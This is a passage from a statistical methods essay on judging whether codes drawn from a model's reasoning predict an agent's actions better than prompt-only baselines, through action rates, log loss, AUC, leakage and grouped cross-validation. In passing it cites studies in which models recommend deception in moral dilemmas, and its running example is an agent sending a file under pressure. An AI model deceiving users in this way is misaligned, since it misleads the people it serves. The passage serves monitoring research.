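The gain with the best predictor was less than half of the gain with the worst. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a more accurate baseline has fewer errors left to correct. But the share of errors that explanations removed also differed, from about 34% for Qwen3-32B to only 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. The last two predictors made about 20,000 predictions each instead of 122,000, which makes the comparison slightly less exact.

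Some of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the studied model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Fitting a correction on training data might have removed some of that bias without any explanations.

### The model's own answer without reasoning

The most direct way to find out what a model would do without its reasoning is to make it act immediately. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) by starting the model's response with the tag that normally comes just before an action. They compared these immediate actions with those the same model took after writing out its reasoning.

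Liu and colleagues' agents carried out simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld, and tool-use tasks in BFCL. The main models were versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained these models on examples of reasoning followed by an action, and checked at several points whether the models' actions matched the reference actions on validation data.

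The accuracy of immediate actions rose in parallel with the accuracy of actions after reasoning, so reasoning still helped throughout, by a roughly constant amount. Liu and colleagues show these accuracies only as curves, so the trend is clearer than the size of the gap. They give overall task scores for a separate set of models trained by reinforcement learning, but these don't compare acting immediately with acting after reasoning. In that set, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of household task and 0.86 on unfamiliar ones.

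For a baseline, agreement between the model's immediate action and its action after reasoning matters more than whether either is correct. This agreement generally rose during training, so the immediate action became a better predictor of the later one. The pattern may depend on the long prompts in these tasks, which include the history of earlier steps. On three sets of short questions about mathematics, medicine and science, agreement did not rise during training.

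The analyst samples several immediate actions for each prompt and uses the share that include the action being predicted as the forecast *f* in the equation above. With few samples, it helps to move this share slightly towards one half, for example by adding 0.5 to the count of samples with the action and 1 to the total number of samples. If the agent sends the file in none of 20 immediate attempts, *f* is then 0.5/21, or about 2.4%, instead of zero.

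A version that takes less compute uses the probabilities of the first word or word fragment the model would write. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) used these probabilities from Gemma 3 1B to sort conversations into four types with 99.4% accuracy. The "refusal" type meant requests that AI assistants tend to refuse, so this is again accuracy at predicting a label for the prompt rather than a recorded action. A classifier on the model's internal activations before it starts to reason may capture even more information, but it usually requires access to the model's weights.

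Immediate actions don't show the effects of reasoning. The correction can adjust for a general shift, such as the model sending the file less often on every prompt after reasoning, but not for a model that becomes more cautious on some prompts and less on others. Turning reasoning off can also change whether the model responds at all. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its own past behaviour with reasoning on and refused the same question with it off. Some providers don't let users turn reasoning off or write the start of a response.

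Further training of the studied model can make an old baseline too weak. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model to make its behaviour and explanations agree. Training the behaviour raised the accuracy of a predictor that never saw the explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%, while training the explanations barely changed it (73.2%). Analysts should therefore refit the baseline for every new version of the model.

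### Equal tuning for the baseline and the codes

Even a strong baseline can lose unfairly if the analyst puts more effort into the codes. The baseline and the model that adds the codes should use the same training rollouts and splits, model type, and range of settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) follows part of this rule by training its baseline predictor on the main predictor's training set without the explanations.

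Writing the codebook is also a form of tuning. Suppose coders read hundreds of rollouts, notice that urgency seems important, and revise the urgency code four times. If the baseline contains only factors listed before the experiment, much more work has gone into the codes than into the baseline. A fair procedure would have someone read the same development prompts and list prompt features that might affect the action. In the running example, that person would probably notice the deadlines. Trying twenty codes and keeping the best three creates the same imbalance unless the analyst also searches among prompt features.

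The baseline must also use the same type of model as the version with codes. Suppose that in another experiment the agent sends the file in 90% of rollouts if the user either sets a deadline or claims to be a manager, but in only 10% if the user does both or neither, and that all four combinations are equally common. A logistic regression that adds the effects of the two features predicts 50% every time, with a log loss of 0.693 nats. Decision trees can learn the combination and reach 0.325. If the analyst uses logistic regression for the baseline and decision trees for the model with codes, even a code assigned by coin flip will seem to add 0.368 nats. Fitting decision trees to the prompt features alone removes this false gain.

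Blandfort and Pawar used development data to choose one configuration of each method for each evaluation, froze it, and then scored it once on the test data. An analyst can choose a baseline the same way, by comparing log loss on development prompts before adding any codes. The analyst can also combine several baselines. When Blandfort and Pawar combined other models' action rates with a model's forecasts of its own behaviour, the result was about as good as the better of the two on each evaluation. Combining baselines may therefore protect against choosing the wrong one more than it improves on the best one.

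After choosing a baseline, the analyst can enter its predicted log-odds as a single feature in both final models and add the codes only to the larger one. The prediction for each training prompt should come from a baseline fitted without that prompt. Otherwise, the predictions will be more accurate on the training prompts than on new ones, and the larger model will give the codes too little weight.

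## The best that any prompt-only predictor can do: per-prompt action rates

Even a carefully chosen baseline may miss something in the prompts that affects the action. Running each prompt many times can show how much it misses. If the model and sampling settings stay the same, the share of rollouts that end in the action approaches a fixed number with more runs, the per-prompt action rate *p*. No predictor that uses only the prompt can do better on average than one that forecasts exactly *p*.

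### The lowest log loss

A prompt-only predictor has the same information about every rollout on a prompt, so it makes the same forecast *q* for all of them. Its expected log loss on that prompt is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*),

where

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The entropy H(*p*) depends only on the prompt's action rate, so no forecast can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the extra loss from a wrong forecast, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. For example, forecasting 1% for an action that happens 10% of the time gives a loss of 0.470 nats, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.145 comes from the error.

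The lowest expected log loss over a set of prompts is therefore the average of H(*p*). In the running example, H(*p*) is 0.325 nats for prompts with no deadline, 0.693 for a deadline this week and 0.325 for a deadline within the hour, for an average of 0.448. The baseline that uses the exact deadline reaches this limit because all prompts with the same deadline have the same action rate.

Economists use a similar limit to judge their theories. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) estimates the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts each distinct case from past outcomes of the same case. It then calculates how much of the possible improvement over a naive guess a theory achieves. Cumulative Prospect Theory, a model of how people value lotteries, has a mean squared error of 67.38. That figure is hard to interpret alone, but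 the theory achieves 95% of the possible improvement. For how people make up random sequences, the best model tested achieves 24%.

The same ratio can measure how good a prompt-only baseline is. In the running example, predicting from the overall action rate alone gives a log loss of 0.693, and adding whether there is a deadline lowers it to 0.516. That is 72% of the possible reduction to 0.448, the lowest log loss any prompt-only predictor can reach, so the remaining 28% must come from something else in the prompt.

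### Prompts that leave nothing to add

H(*p*) is also the most that any set of codes can lower the log loss on a prompt, since log loss can't fall below zero. H(*p*) is zero when the action rate is 0 or 1 and highest when the rate is 50%. This is why the values code lowers the log loss by 0.193 nats on prompts with a 50% rate but only 0.073 on those with a 10% or 90% rate.

Suppose an experiment has 100 prompts, of which 80 never lead to the action and 20 lead to it half the time. The overall rate is 10%, so a baseline that uses only this rate has a log loss of 0.325 nats. Per-prompt rates lower it to 0.139. Codes can lower the average loss by at most another 0.139, and only through the 20 mixed prompts. A small average gain could therefore mean that the codes carry little information about the action, or just that most prompts already determine it.

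Real experiments can contain many such prompts. *Think Before You Lie* sampled five reasoning texts for each moral dilemma at a temperature of 1.0. The other four recommendations rarely differed from the first when it was honest, but often did when it was deceptive. Many of the dilemmas probably have a deception rate near zero, which would leave little variation for codes to predict.

An analyst could choose more prompts with intermediate action rates, but this changes the quantity under study. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the measured completeness of a model also depends on which cases the experimenter includes. Reporting the distribution of action rates next to the average gain shows readers how much the codes could have improved prediction.

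### The highest AUC

Ranking rollouts by *p* gives the highest AUC that any prompt-only predictor can reach. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, prove a stronger result, that at every false positive rate, no other score based on the same information finds a larger share of the positive cases. Their formulas also give the value of the best AUC:

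best AUC = 1/2 + E|*p* − *p*′| / (4*m*(1 − *m*)).

Here *p* and *p*′ are the action rates for two prompts drawn at random, E|*p* − *p*′| is the average absolute difference between them, and *m* is the overall action rate. If every prompt has the same action rate, the difference is zero and the best AUC is 0.5.

In the running example, there are 9 equally likely combinations of two random prompts. The two rates are the same in 3 of them, differ by 0.4 in 4 of them, and differ by 0.8 in the other 2. The average difference is 3.2/9, or 0.356. Since *m* is 0.5, the denominator is 1 and the best AUC is 0.856.

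A baseline can reach this AUC with the wrong probabilities because AUC depends only on their order. Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% for the three kinds of prompt also give 0.856, but their log loss is 0.525 nats instead of 0.448. Adding codes to such a baseline might lower its log loss just by correcting the probabilities, so the limit on log loss is a better check than the limit on AUC that a baseline is complete.

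### Estimating the rates from rollouts

The analyst has to estimate *p* from a limited number of rollouts. If *k* of *n* rollouts end in the action, the obvious estimate is *k*/*n*. But if the true rate is 10%, there is about a 35% chance that none of ten rollouts will end in the action. The estimate is then zero, and the log loss is infinite if a later rollout does end in the action.

As with immediate actions, the usual solution is to add a small constant *γ* to the count of each outcome:

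estimated rate = (*k* + *γ*) / (*n* + 2*γ*).

With no actions in ten rollouts, *γ* = 1/2 gives an estimated action rate of 4.5% and *γ* = 1 gives 8.3%. Using *γ* = 1, which goes back to Laplace, corresponds to treating all rates as equally likely before seeing any data (Mourtada, 2025, *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*). Using *γ* = 1/2 corresponds to a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior (*Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*, 2021), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. The best constant for predicting the next outcome is about 0.509 (*Batch Universal Prediction*, 2024), so one half is close enough.

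Estimation error still adds to the log loss on new rollouts. In *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) review results showing that, for a binary outcome, the best method has a worst-case average penalty of about 1/(2*n*) nats. This is 0.05 with ten rollouts per prompt and 0.01 with fifty. In the running example, adding one half gives a slightly smaller penalty of 0.038 nats with ten rollouts, which raises the log loss from 0.448 to 0.486.

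The analyst can also learn from the other prompts how strongly to adjust the estimates. *Beta-binomial shrinkage* assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution across prompts, with two parameters, *α* and *β*, fitted to the training prompts. The estimate is then

(*k* + *α*) / (*n* + *α* + *β*).

This is the same as adding *α* + *β* imaginary rollouts at the average action rate, *α*/(*α* + *β*). If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 9.5, the average rate is 5%. A prompt with no actions in ten rollouts gets an estimate of 2.5%, and one with three gets 17.5%. The more alike the prompts are, the larger *α* + *β* is and the closer the estimates are to the average. In the running example, the rates differ so much that matching their mean and variance gives *α* = *β* = 0.67, which is close to adding one half.

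Shrinking each rate towards the forecast of a feature-based baseline may work better than shrinking it towards the overall average. In the running example, this would pull every prompt's estimate towards the rate for its deadline, which is the correct target. A poor baseline would pull the estimates in the wrong direction, so the analyst should use the training data to set how much weight the baseline gets.

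Researchers with access to a model's output probabilities can average them instead of counting how often an output occurs. Anwar and colleagues generate 16 reasoning texts per prompt and average the probability that the model gives to an output after each one. This can reduce noise only if the model is still uncertain after reasoning. Gemma 3 27B gave its recommendations probabilities above 0.9 in the texts that *Think Before You Lie* used for its prediction test, so averaging would be little better than counting there.

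### Keeping a rollout's outcome out of its own rate

Including the outcome to be predicted in the rate estimate makes the baseline look too good. If the analyst estimates each rate from ten rollouts and scores the raw rates on the same ten, the expected log loss in the running example is 0.391 nats. This is below the limit of 0.448, so no prompt-only predictor could achieve it on new rollouts. Comparing codes with this baseline could understate how much they add.

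With *n* rollouts per prompt, each outcome makes up 1/*n* of its own rate, so the leak is worst when *n* is small. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) explains this for group averages. It found that computing them before splitting the data raised the AUC by 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the type of model. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found a similar average increase of 0.021 across 1,208 data sets. The outcome can also leak through the overall average that shrinkage uses. *TabDAG* (2026) points out that this average must exclude the row's own outcome too.

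Leaving each rollout out when calculating its own rate fixes this problem but makes the AUC within a prompt too low. Suppose 5 of 10 rollouts on a prompt end in the action. For a rollout with the action, the other nine contain four actions, so its rate is 4/9. For a rollout without it, the other nine contain five, so its rate is 5/9. Every rollout with the action therefore scores lower than every rollout without it, and the AUC within this prompt is 0. It should be 0.5, because the prompt gives no information about which of its rollouts will end in the action.

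*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports the same effect in whole data sets. When one case was left out at a time, the average outcome of the remaining cases had a correlation of −1 with the outcome left out. Logistic regression on random data should have an AUC of 0.5, but its mean AUC was 0.23 because its predictions stayed close to the average outcome of the remaining cases.

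With many prompts, the reversal is easy to miss. Most pairs in a pooled AUC come from different prompts, where the leave-one-out rates cause no bias, and the average log loss is still a fair estimate of the loss from predicting with nine rollouts. The problem is more serious when the rate is used as a feature in a model that can also distinguish prompts. In the example above, the model could learn to predict the action whenever the rate is below one half, and be right on all ten training rollouts. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) shows that a single threshold can separate the training outcomes perfectly in this way. The rule is useless on new rollouts because they would all get the same rate of 5/10.

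The reversal can also make a useless code look helpful. If a model gives enough weight to a code assigned by coin flip, the expected AUC within the prompt rises from 0 to 0.25, because the code puts some of the reversed pairs in the right order by chance.

Austin and colleagues correct the problem by removing one more case, chosen at random from those with the opposite outcome. Both groups in the example would then get 4/8. This works when the data have a single overall rate, but not for comparing many prompts. Every rollout of a prompt with six actions would get 5/8, so each rate would again depend on every outcome, including the one to be predicted.

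The simplest remedy is to estimate the rates from separate rollouts. With 20 rollouts per prompt, the analyst could use ten for the rate and the other ten to fit and test the codes. Prokhorenkova and colleagues object that setting data aside leaves less for training. That matters less here because the analyst can usually generate more rollouts, and doesn't have to code the ones used for the rate, only record their final actions.

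When new rollouts are too expensive, an alternative is the method that Prokhorenkova and colleagues recommend, which puts the observations in random order and calculates each rate only from earlier ones. No outcome is then included in the rate used to predict it, but the first few rates are very noisy, a serious drawback with only ten rollouts per prompt.

### How noisy rates give codes false credit

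Noisy action rates can make codes appear to add more to prediction than they do, even when the rates come from separate rollouts. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this general problem using the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a much noisier measure, left a statistically significant link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions with 120 observations each.

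In the running example, the deadline corresponds to the temperature and an estimated action rate to the heat ratings. The urgency code adds nothing when the true rate is available, but it seems to add something when the rate is estimated from only a few rollouts. The table assumes a baseline that predicts as well as possible from the action count in separate rollouts, given that the only possible rates are 10%, 50% and 90%.

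| Separate rollouts per prompt | Log loss of the baseline | Apparent gain from the urgency code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.506 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.004 |
| No limit | 0.448 | 0 |

In this example, adding the urgency code to one rollout lowers the log loss from 0.599 to 0.557, exactly as much as a second rollout would, because the code appears at the same rate as the action on every prompt. Other codes could help more or less than this, but any code that reflects the prompt can substitute for missing rollouts in the same way.

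Sampling more rollouts per prompt helps because it makes each prompt's estimated action rate more accurate. Adding more prompts doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the estimate of the false gain more precise and so makes a significance test more likely to detect it. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with 30,000 observations and correlations of 0.2, the false positive rate was 25% when 80% of the variance in the measurements was real and 76% when only 40% was.

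### Separating the code's information from the prompt's

An identity from information theory shows how much of a code's gain comes from the prompt. Let *A* be the action, *C* the code, *P* the full prompt and *F* the prompt features in the baseline. The conditional mutual information I(*A*; *C* | *F*) is how much the code lowers the log loss of the best predictor that uses *F*.

The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to write what the code and the full prompt together add to the features. Either the code or the prompt can come first:

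I(*A*; *C*, *P* | *F*) = I(*A*; *C* | *F*) + I(*A*; *P* | *F*, *C*)

I(*A*; *C*, *P* | *F*) = I(*A*; *P* | *F*) + I(*A*; *C* | *P*, *F*).

The features are part of the prompt, so I(*A*; *C* | *P*, *F*) is the same as I(*A*; *C* | *P*). Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

I(*A*; *C* | *F*) = I(*A*; *C* | *P*) + I(*A*; *P* | *F*) − I(*A*; *P* | *F*, *C*).

| Term | Meaning | Urgency code, no features |
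|---|---|---|
| I(*A*; *C* \| *F*) | What the code adds to the baseline | 0.094 |
| I(*A*; *C* \| *P*) | What the code adds among rollouts on the same prompt | 0 |
| I(*A*; *P* \| *F*) | What the baseline's features miss about the prompt | 0.245 |
| I(*A*; *P* \| *F*, *C*) | What is still missing once the baseline includes the code | 0.151 |

The log losses from earlier confirm these numbers. Without features, adding the full prompt lowers the best log loss from 0.693 nats to 0.448, a difference of 0.245. With the urgency code alone, adding the prompt lowers it from 0.599 to 0.448, a difference of 0.151. The identity then gives 0 + 0.245 − 0.151 = 0.094, so the code's entire gain comes from information about the prompt that the baseline missed. If the baseline includes whether there is a deadline, the same calculation gives 0 + 0.068 − 0.056 = 0.012. For the values code without features,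 it gives 0.113 + 0.245 − 0.165 = 0.193, so more than half of the gain remains after accounting for the full prompt.

The identity also shows why the action rate is a good baseline. If *F* is the true rate, the rest of the prompt adds no information about the action, so I(*A*; *P* | *F*) is zero. The last term can only reduce the result, so information from the prompt cannot be wrongly attributed to the code.

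A code can get too little credit when the baseline includes only the action rate. Suppose every prompt has an action rate of 50%. On half of the prompts, the agent sends the file exactly when its reasoning mentions the manager, and on the other half, exactly when it doesn't. Adding this code to the action rate gains nothing, but adding it to the full prompt predicts every action and gains 0.693 nats. The identity gives 0.693 + 0 − 0.693 = 0. To find such an effect, the analyst has to let the code's weight vary with the features of the prompt.

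### When the limit no longer applies

No prompt-only predictor can beat the true action rates, but some can beat estimates of them. In the running example, rates estimated from ten rollouts per prompt, with one half added to each count, have a log loss of 0.486 nats, while a baseline that uses the deadline can reach 0.448 without those rollouts, so both the estimated rate and the prompt features are worth including. With very small samples, it may even be hard to identify the dilemma, since a scenario with a 20% rate of deception has about a one in three chance of showing no deception in five rollouts.

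A measured rate also applies only to the model version and sampling settings used to measure it. Suppose an update raises the rate on some prompts from 10% to 30%. The old forecast of 10% now has a log loss of 0.765 nats, compared with 0.611 for the correct forecast and 0.693 for one of 50%. Codes could make up much of this difference even if they carried no information about individual rollouts. Instructions about how long to reason can also change the rate. *Think Before You Lie* found that models generally became more honest as they wrote more sentences before answering.

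Action rates measured on one model may also predict another model's actions poorly. *Think Before You Lie* identified the scenarios in which each model switched from recommending deception when answering immediately to recommending honesty after reasoning. On average across pairs of models, both models made this switch in only 17% of the scenarios where at least one did.

A new prompt has no measured action rate. Even a paraphrase counts as new, since paraphrasing the dilemmas in *Think Before You Lie* changed many of the deceptive recommendations to honest ones. The analyst can run the new prompt many times to measure its rate, or predict the rate from the prompt's features and accept a weaker baseline. To test how well those features predict rates for new prompts, the analyst has to keep whole prompts out of the training data.

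## Splitting the data so that whole prompts are held out

Splitting rollouts at random puts some rollouts of nearly every prompt in both the training and the test data. With 50 prompts and 100 rollouts of each, five-fold cross-validation on random rows leaves about 80 rollouts of every prompt for training. A predictive model can learn each prompt's action rate from those 80 and apply it to the other 20. This is fine if the aim is to predict more rollouts of the same 50 prompts, but the score is poor evidence of how well the model would predict actions on other prompts.

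### How a model can identify a prompt

Any feature that stays constant within a prompt and differs between prompts can act as an identifier, even if it has nothing to do with the action. Suppose every prompt in the running example has a different length, unrelated to its deadline. A deep decision tree can separate the 50 prompts by length and store an action rate for each. Tested on random rows, the tree has a log loss of about 0.45 nats and an AUC of about 0.85, close to the best any prompt-only predictor can do. On a new prompt, it uses the rate of the training prompt closest in length. Its AUC is then 0.5 and its log loss about 1.03, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time.

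Medical researchers know this problem from data with many records per patient. Saeb and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, imagine diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten records per person and a random split, the algorithm can match each test record to the same person's training records, so it is right every time. When all the records of the people being tested are kept out of training, its accuracy is roughly 50%.

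If each prompt has its own setting, codes such as "mentions a hospital" or "mentions a bank" may together also reveal which prompt a rollout came from. In the running example, such codes could appear to improve predictions on randomly held-out rows by up to 0.245 nats over a baseline that uses only the overall action rate, even if they don't improve predictions on new prompts.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) shows how much the split can matter in a nested comparison. The baseline predicts whether an agent's run will fail from its numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. The larger model adds four features that summarise how the steps depend on earlier ones. On runs from SWE-agent, a coding agent, these features raised the AUC by 0.085 when Zhao split the runs at random, but lowered it by 0.011 when all runs of a task stayed together. On the customer-service tasks of tau-bench, the gain fell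 from 0.046 to 0.028. Zhao could not estimate the uncertainty of the SWE-agent result by resampling tasks, because too few tasks had a successful run, so the sign and exact size of the small negative figure are uncertain.

Some studies of language models still split their data at random. In one analysis, *RCCM* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a study of reasoning prompts, splits 7,140 responses at random and predicts whether the answer is correct with an AUC of 0.802. Zhang and Zhang warn that the same questions can appear on both sides of the split. The result therefore describes an association within their data and may not hold for new questions.

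### The SkillsBench reanalysis

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found an identifier problem and a second leak that holding out whole tasks doesn't fix. They reanalysed SkillsBench, which runs coding agents on tasks with and without "skills", meaning folders of instructions and scripts for that kind of task. Each of the 1,421 cells in their data contains the results of one agent configuration on one task, from at most three runs with the skill and at most three without.

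They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict whether the skill lowered the average score in a cell. The full version used 17 features: the score without the skill, an indicator for the software that ran the agent, and 15 descriptions of the skill folder, such as its size. The skill can't lower a score that is already zero, so the most informative AUCs come from the 598 cells where the score without the skill was above zero.

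| Features | AUC, cells split at random | AUC, whole tasks held out |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the skill and agent software | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| All 17 features | 0.646 | 0.524 |

The 15 descriptions are the same in every cell of a task, so the forest could use them to identify the task and base its prediction on how often the skill had lowered the score there. The apparent gain from adding them was 0.135 with a random split and 0.026 with whole tasks held out. The 0.026 gain varied between random seeds by about its own size. The forests with and without the descriptions also differed in the number and depth of their trees, so even this small gain may not come from the descriptions.

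As a check, Zhang and Long shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the runs in each cell, which removes any real effect of the skill. After retraining, the 17-feature forest still had an AUC of 0.847, compared with 0.88 for all cells in the real data.

Task identity probably matters less than the overlap between the feature and the outcome. The score without the skill is a feature, and it is also subtracted from the score with the skill to determine the outcome. Suppose three of a cell's six runs succeed, and shuffling assigns three runs to each group. If two of the successes land in the group without the skill, that group scores 2/3 and the other 1/3, so the skill seems to have done harm. If only one lands there, the skill seems to have helped. The feature therefore predicts the outcome perfectly in this cell, even though the labels are random.

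Holding out whole tasks does not remove this leak, because the leak occurs inside each cell. When Zhang and Long held out whole tasks, the AUC across all cells fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. The remedy is to calculate the feature and the outcome from separate runs, just as per-prompt action rates should come from separate rollouts. When they tested on separate runs, the forest had an AUC of 0.70, while checking whether the score without the skill was above zero gave 0.67.

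The outcome was a drop in a task score, and the features described skill folders rather than anything the agents wrote, so none of this is evidence about coded reasoning.

### The grouped procedure

With 50 prompts and 100 rollouts of each, grouped cross-validation works as follows.

1. Label every rollout with its group, which in the simplest case is its prompt identifier.
2. Assign whole groups to five folds of ten prompts each, and save the assignment.
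3. Set one fold aside. Use only the other 40 prompts to scale the features, select features and codes, correct any forecasts and choose penalties.
4. Fit the baseline and the model with codes on those 40 prompts, and predict each rollout in the remaining fold once with each model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other four folds.

Every rollout then has a prediction from each of the two models, neither of which was trained on that rollout's prompt. Both models must use the same folds. Otherwise, one might get an easier set of training prompts, and the difference between them would partly reflect luck.

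Choosing the penalties in step 3 requires a second cross-validation inside the training data, known as nested tuning. The analyst can divide the 40 training prompts into four inner folds of ten whole prompts. If the inner folds were random instead, the chosen penalty would probably be too weak, because models that memorize each prompt's action rate would score well. If the final models use the baseline's prediction as a feature, the same inner folds can be used to produce that prediction for the training prompts.

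Skipping the inner round makes the result too optimistic, because the analyst would choose the best-scoring setting and report its score on the same data. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* found this bias in data sets with up to 100 cases, and the bias shrank as the number of cases grew. An experiment with 50 prompts may have the same problem even with 5,000 rows, because rollouts of the same prompt don't show how well a setting works on new prompts.

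Hand-picked features need the same care. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predict which coding tasks agents will solve. They choose their penalties by cross-validation within the training tasks, as in step 3. But they had already picked 15 of 28 features by hand, using a different random seed from the final experiment to limit overfitting. Changing the seed only reassigns the same tasks to different folds, so the choice of features may have benefited from the test data. Choosing features on a separate set of development tasks would avoid this.

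The analyst can check the split by shuffling outcomes between groups. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers trained classifiers on records of children's movements. When they split the records at random, the classifiers could identify the individual child with 100% accuracy. The researchers then gave all of a child's records the same randomly chosen diagnosis. The classifiers still predicted these diagnoses better than chance, which they could only do by recognising the child.

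The test assumes that each child has a single diagnosis, but one prompt can lead to both actions. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* notes that the test does not directly apply to such data. One way to adapt it is to exchange whole lists of outcomes between prompts, so that each prompt gets another's 100 outcomes in random order. After this exchange, the tree that uses prompt length would still have an AUC of about 0.85 if rows were split at random, but about 0.5 if folds were grouped by prompt.

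### What counts as one group

Two prompts can have different identifiers and still be nearly the same. If one paraphrase of a request is in the training data and another is in the test data, the predictor may reuse the first one's action rate for the second. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which tests a defence for AI agents, therefore keeps all paraphrases of a user task in the same fold. Prompts made from one template can leak information in the same way. If an experiment has five paraphrases and five levels of escalation for each scenario, grouping by scenario would keep 25 prompts together in one fold.

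The right group depends on what "new" means in the conclusion.

| What the conclusion is about | What to keep together |
|---|---|
| New wordings of known scenarios | All rollouts of a prompt |
| New scenarios of a known type | All paraphrases and versions of a scenario |
| New types of scenario | All scenarios in a family, such as requests for confidential files |

Holding out larger groups makes the test harder but leaves fewer groups. If 50 prompts come from only four families, holding out one family removes about a quarter of the data, and the result depends heavily on which four families the experiment included. I would usually hold out whole scenarios and, if there are enough families, also report a split by family as a check.

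Zhao also trained models on five collections of agent runs and tested them on a sixth. He compared the dependency features with features from a counterfeit graph, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but different ones. Where the real features had their largest lead, the counterfeit features predicted better once Zhao withheld the test collection's whole task family from training.

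Grouping rows before the split has no effect when every group has a single row. Zhao points this out for the SWE-Gym collection, which has one run per task. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, makes a similar point about data without near-duplicates. An unchanged score in such data is not evidence that related prompts are harmless. The analyst should look for related prompts by checking records of how the prompts were made and searching for similar texts.

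*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, M. A. Little's response to Saeb and colleagues, argues that an important problem remains even when whole subjects are held out. One problem with prompts is that the training and test data can share an accidental pattern. If every urgent request in the experiment comes from a manager, a model could rely on the word "manager" and do well in every fold, then fail when a colleague makes an urgent request. Detecting this requires prompts that break the pattern.

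### Balanced folds and two ways to compute AUC

A poor assignment of prompts to folds can distort the scores even when no prompt appears in both the training and test data. Suppose an analyst splits the running example into three folds, each with only one kind of deadline, and the model predicts the overall action rate in its training data.

| Fold set aside | Action rate in the fold | Forecast from the other two folds |
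|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 10% | 70% |
| Deadline this week | 50% | 50% |
| Deadline within the hour | 90% | 30% |

The forecasts are in exactly the wrong order. Within each fold, all rollouts get the same forecast, so the AUC is 0.5, but pooling the predictions from all three folds gives an AUC of 0.144. The log loss is 0.977 nats instead of 0.693. Any code that weakens this reversed order would seem to improve the pooled AUC.

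Balancing the folds removes most of the problem. If each fold has the same mix of deadlines, every forecast is 50%, the pooled AUC is 0.5 and the log loss is 0.693. "Stratified grouped" splitting keeps each group together and makes the share of positive outcomes as similar as possible across folds. *Gate AI* switched to this method because ordinary grouped splitting mixed the effect of leakage with the effect of differences in those shares.

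Perfect balance is rarely possible with few prompts, so the choice between pooling predictions and averaging the AUC of each fold still matters. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* found in breast cancer data that the pooled AUC was substantially too low when folds were unbalanced, while the average over folds was not. The cause is the same as in the leave-one-out results of Austin and colleagues, who also show that the effect persists when several cases are left out at a time and can bias tuning against stronger penalties. But the two ways of computing AUC performed similarly in preliminary experiments in the study of tuning bias above, so the difference may often be small.

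Averaging AUC over folds also has drawbacks. With five equal folds, it compares only about a fifth of the pairs of rollouts that pooling would, and AUC is undefined for any fold in which the agent never takes the action. Averaging over balanced folds still seems the safer default. Log loss doesn't require this choice because it scores each rollout separately, so averaging over equal folds gives the same result as averaging over all rollouts.

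### New prompts and known prompts

Measuring how much the codes add on prompts the model has never seen requires a different split and a different baseline from measuring it on prompts whose action rates are already known.

| | New prompts | Known prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | All rollouts of some prompts | Some rollouts of every prompt |
| Baseline | Features or text of the prompt | Per-prompt action rate, plus features |
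| Typical use | Monitoring requests nobody has tested | Explaining why runs on one prompt differ |

For known prompts, the analyst might use 20 of each prompt's 100 rollouts to estimate its action rate, then divide the other 80 into five parts for cross-validation. Codes that only identify the prompt add little accuracy here, because the baseline already includes that prompt's action rate.

It may seem natural to combine the strictest split with the strongest baseline by giving each prompt its own weight and then holding out whole prompts. This fails because nothing in the training data can determine the weight of a held-out prompt. Suppose the model is

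log-odds of the action = *a*ⱼ + *ck*,

where *a*ⱼ is the weight for prompt *j*, *k* is the code and *c* is its weight. Only rollouts of prompt *j* contain any information about *a*ⱼ. If they are all in the test fold, every value of *a*ⱼ fits the training data equally well, and a penalty would typically pull it to the average. The supposedly strong baseline then predicts something close to the overall rate for every test prompt, and the codes get credit for everything they reveal about the prompt. In the running example, the urgency code would again seem to add 0.094 nats, although it adds nothing beside the exact deadline or accurate action rates.

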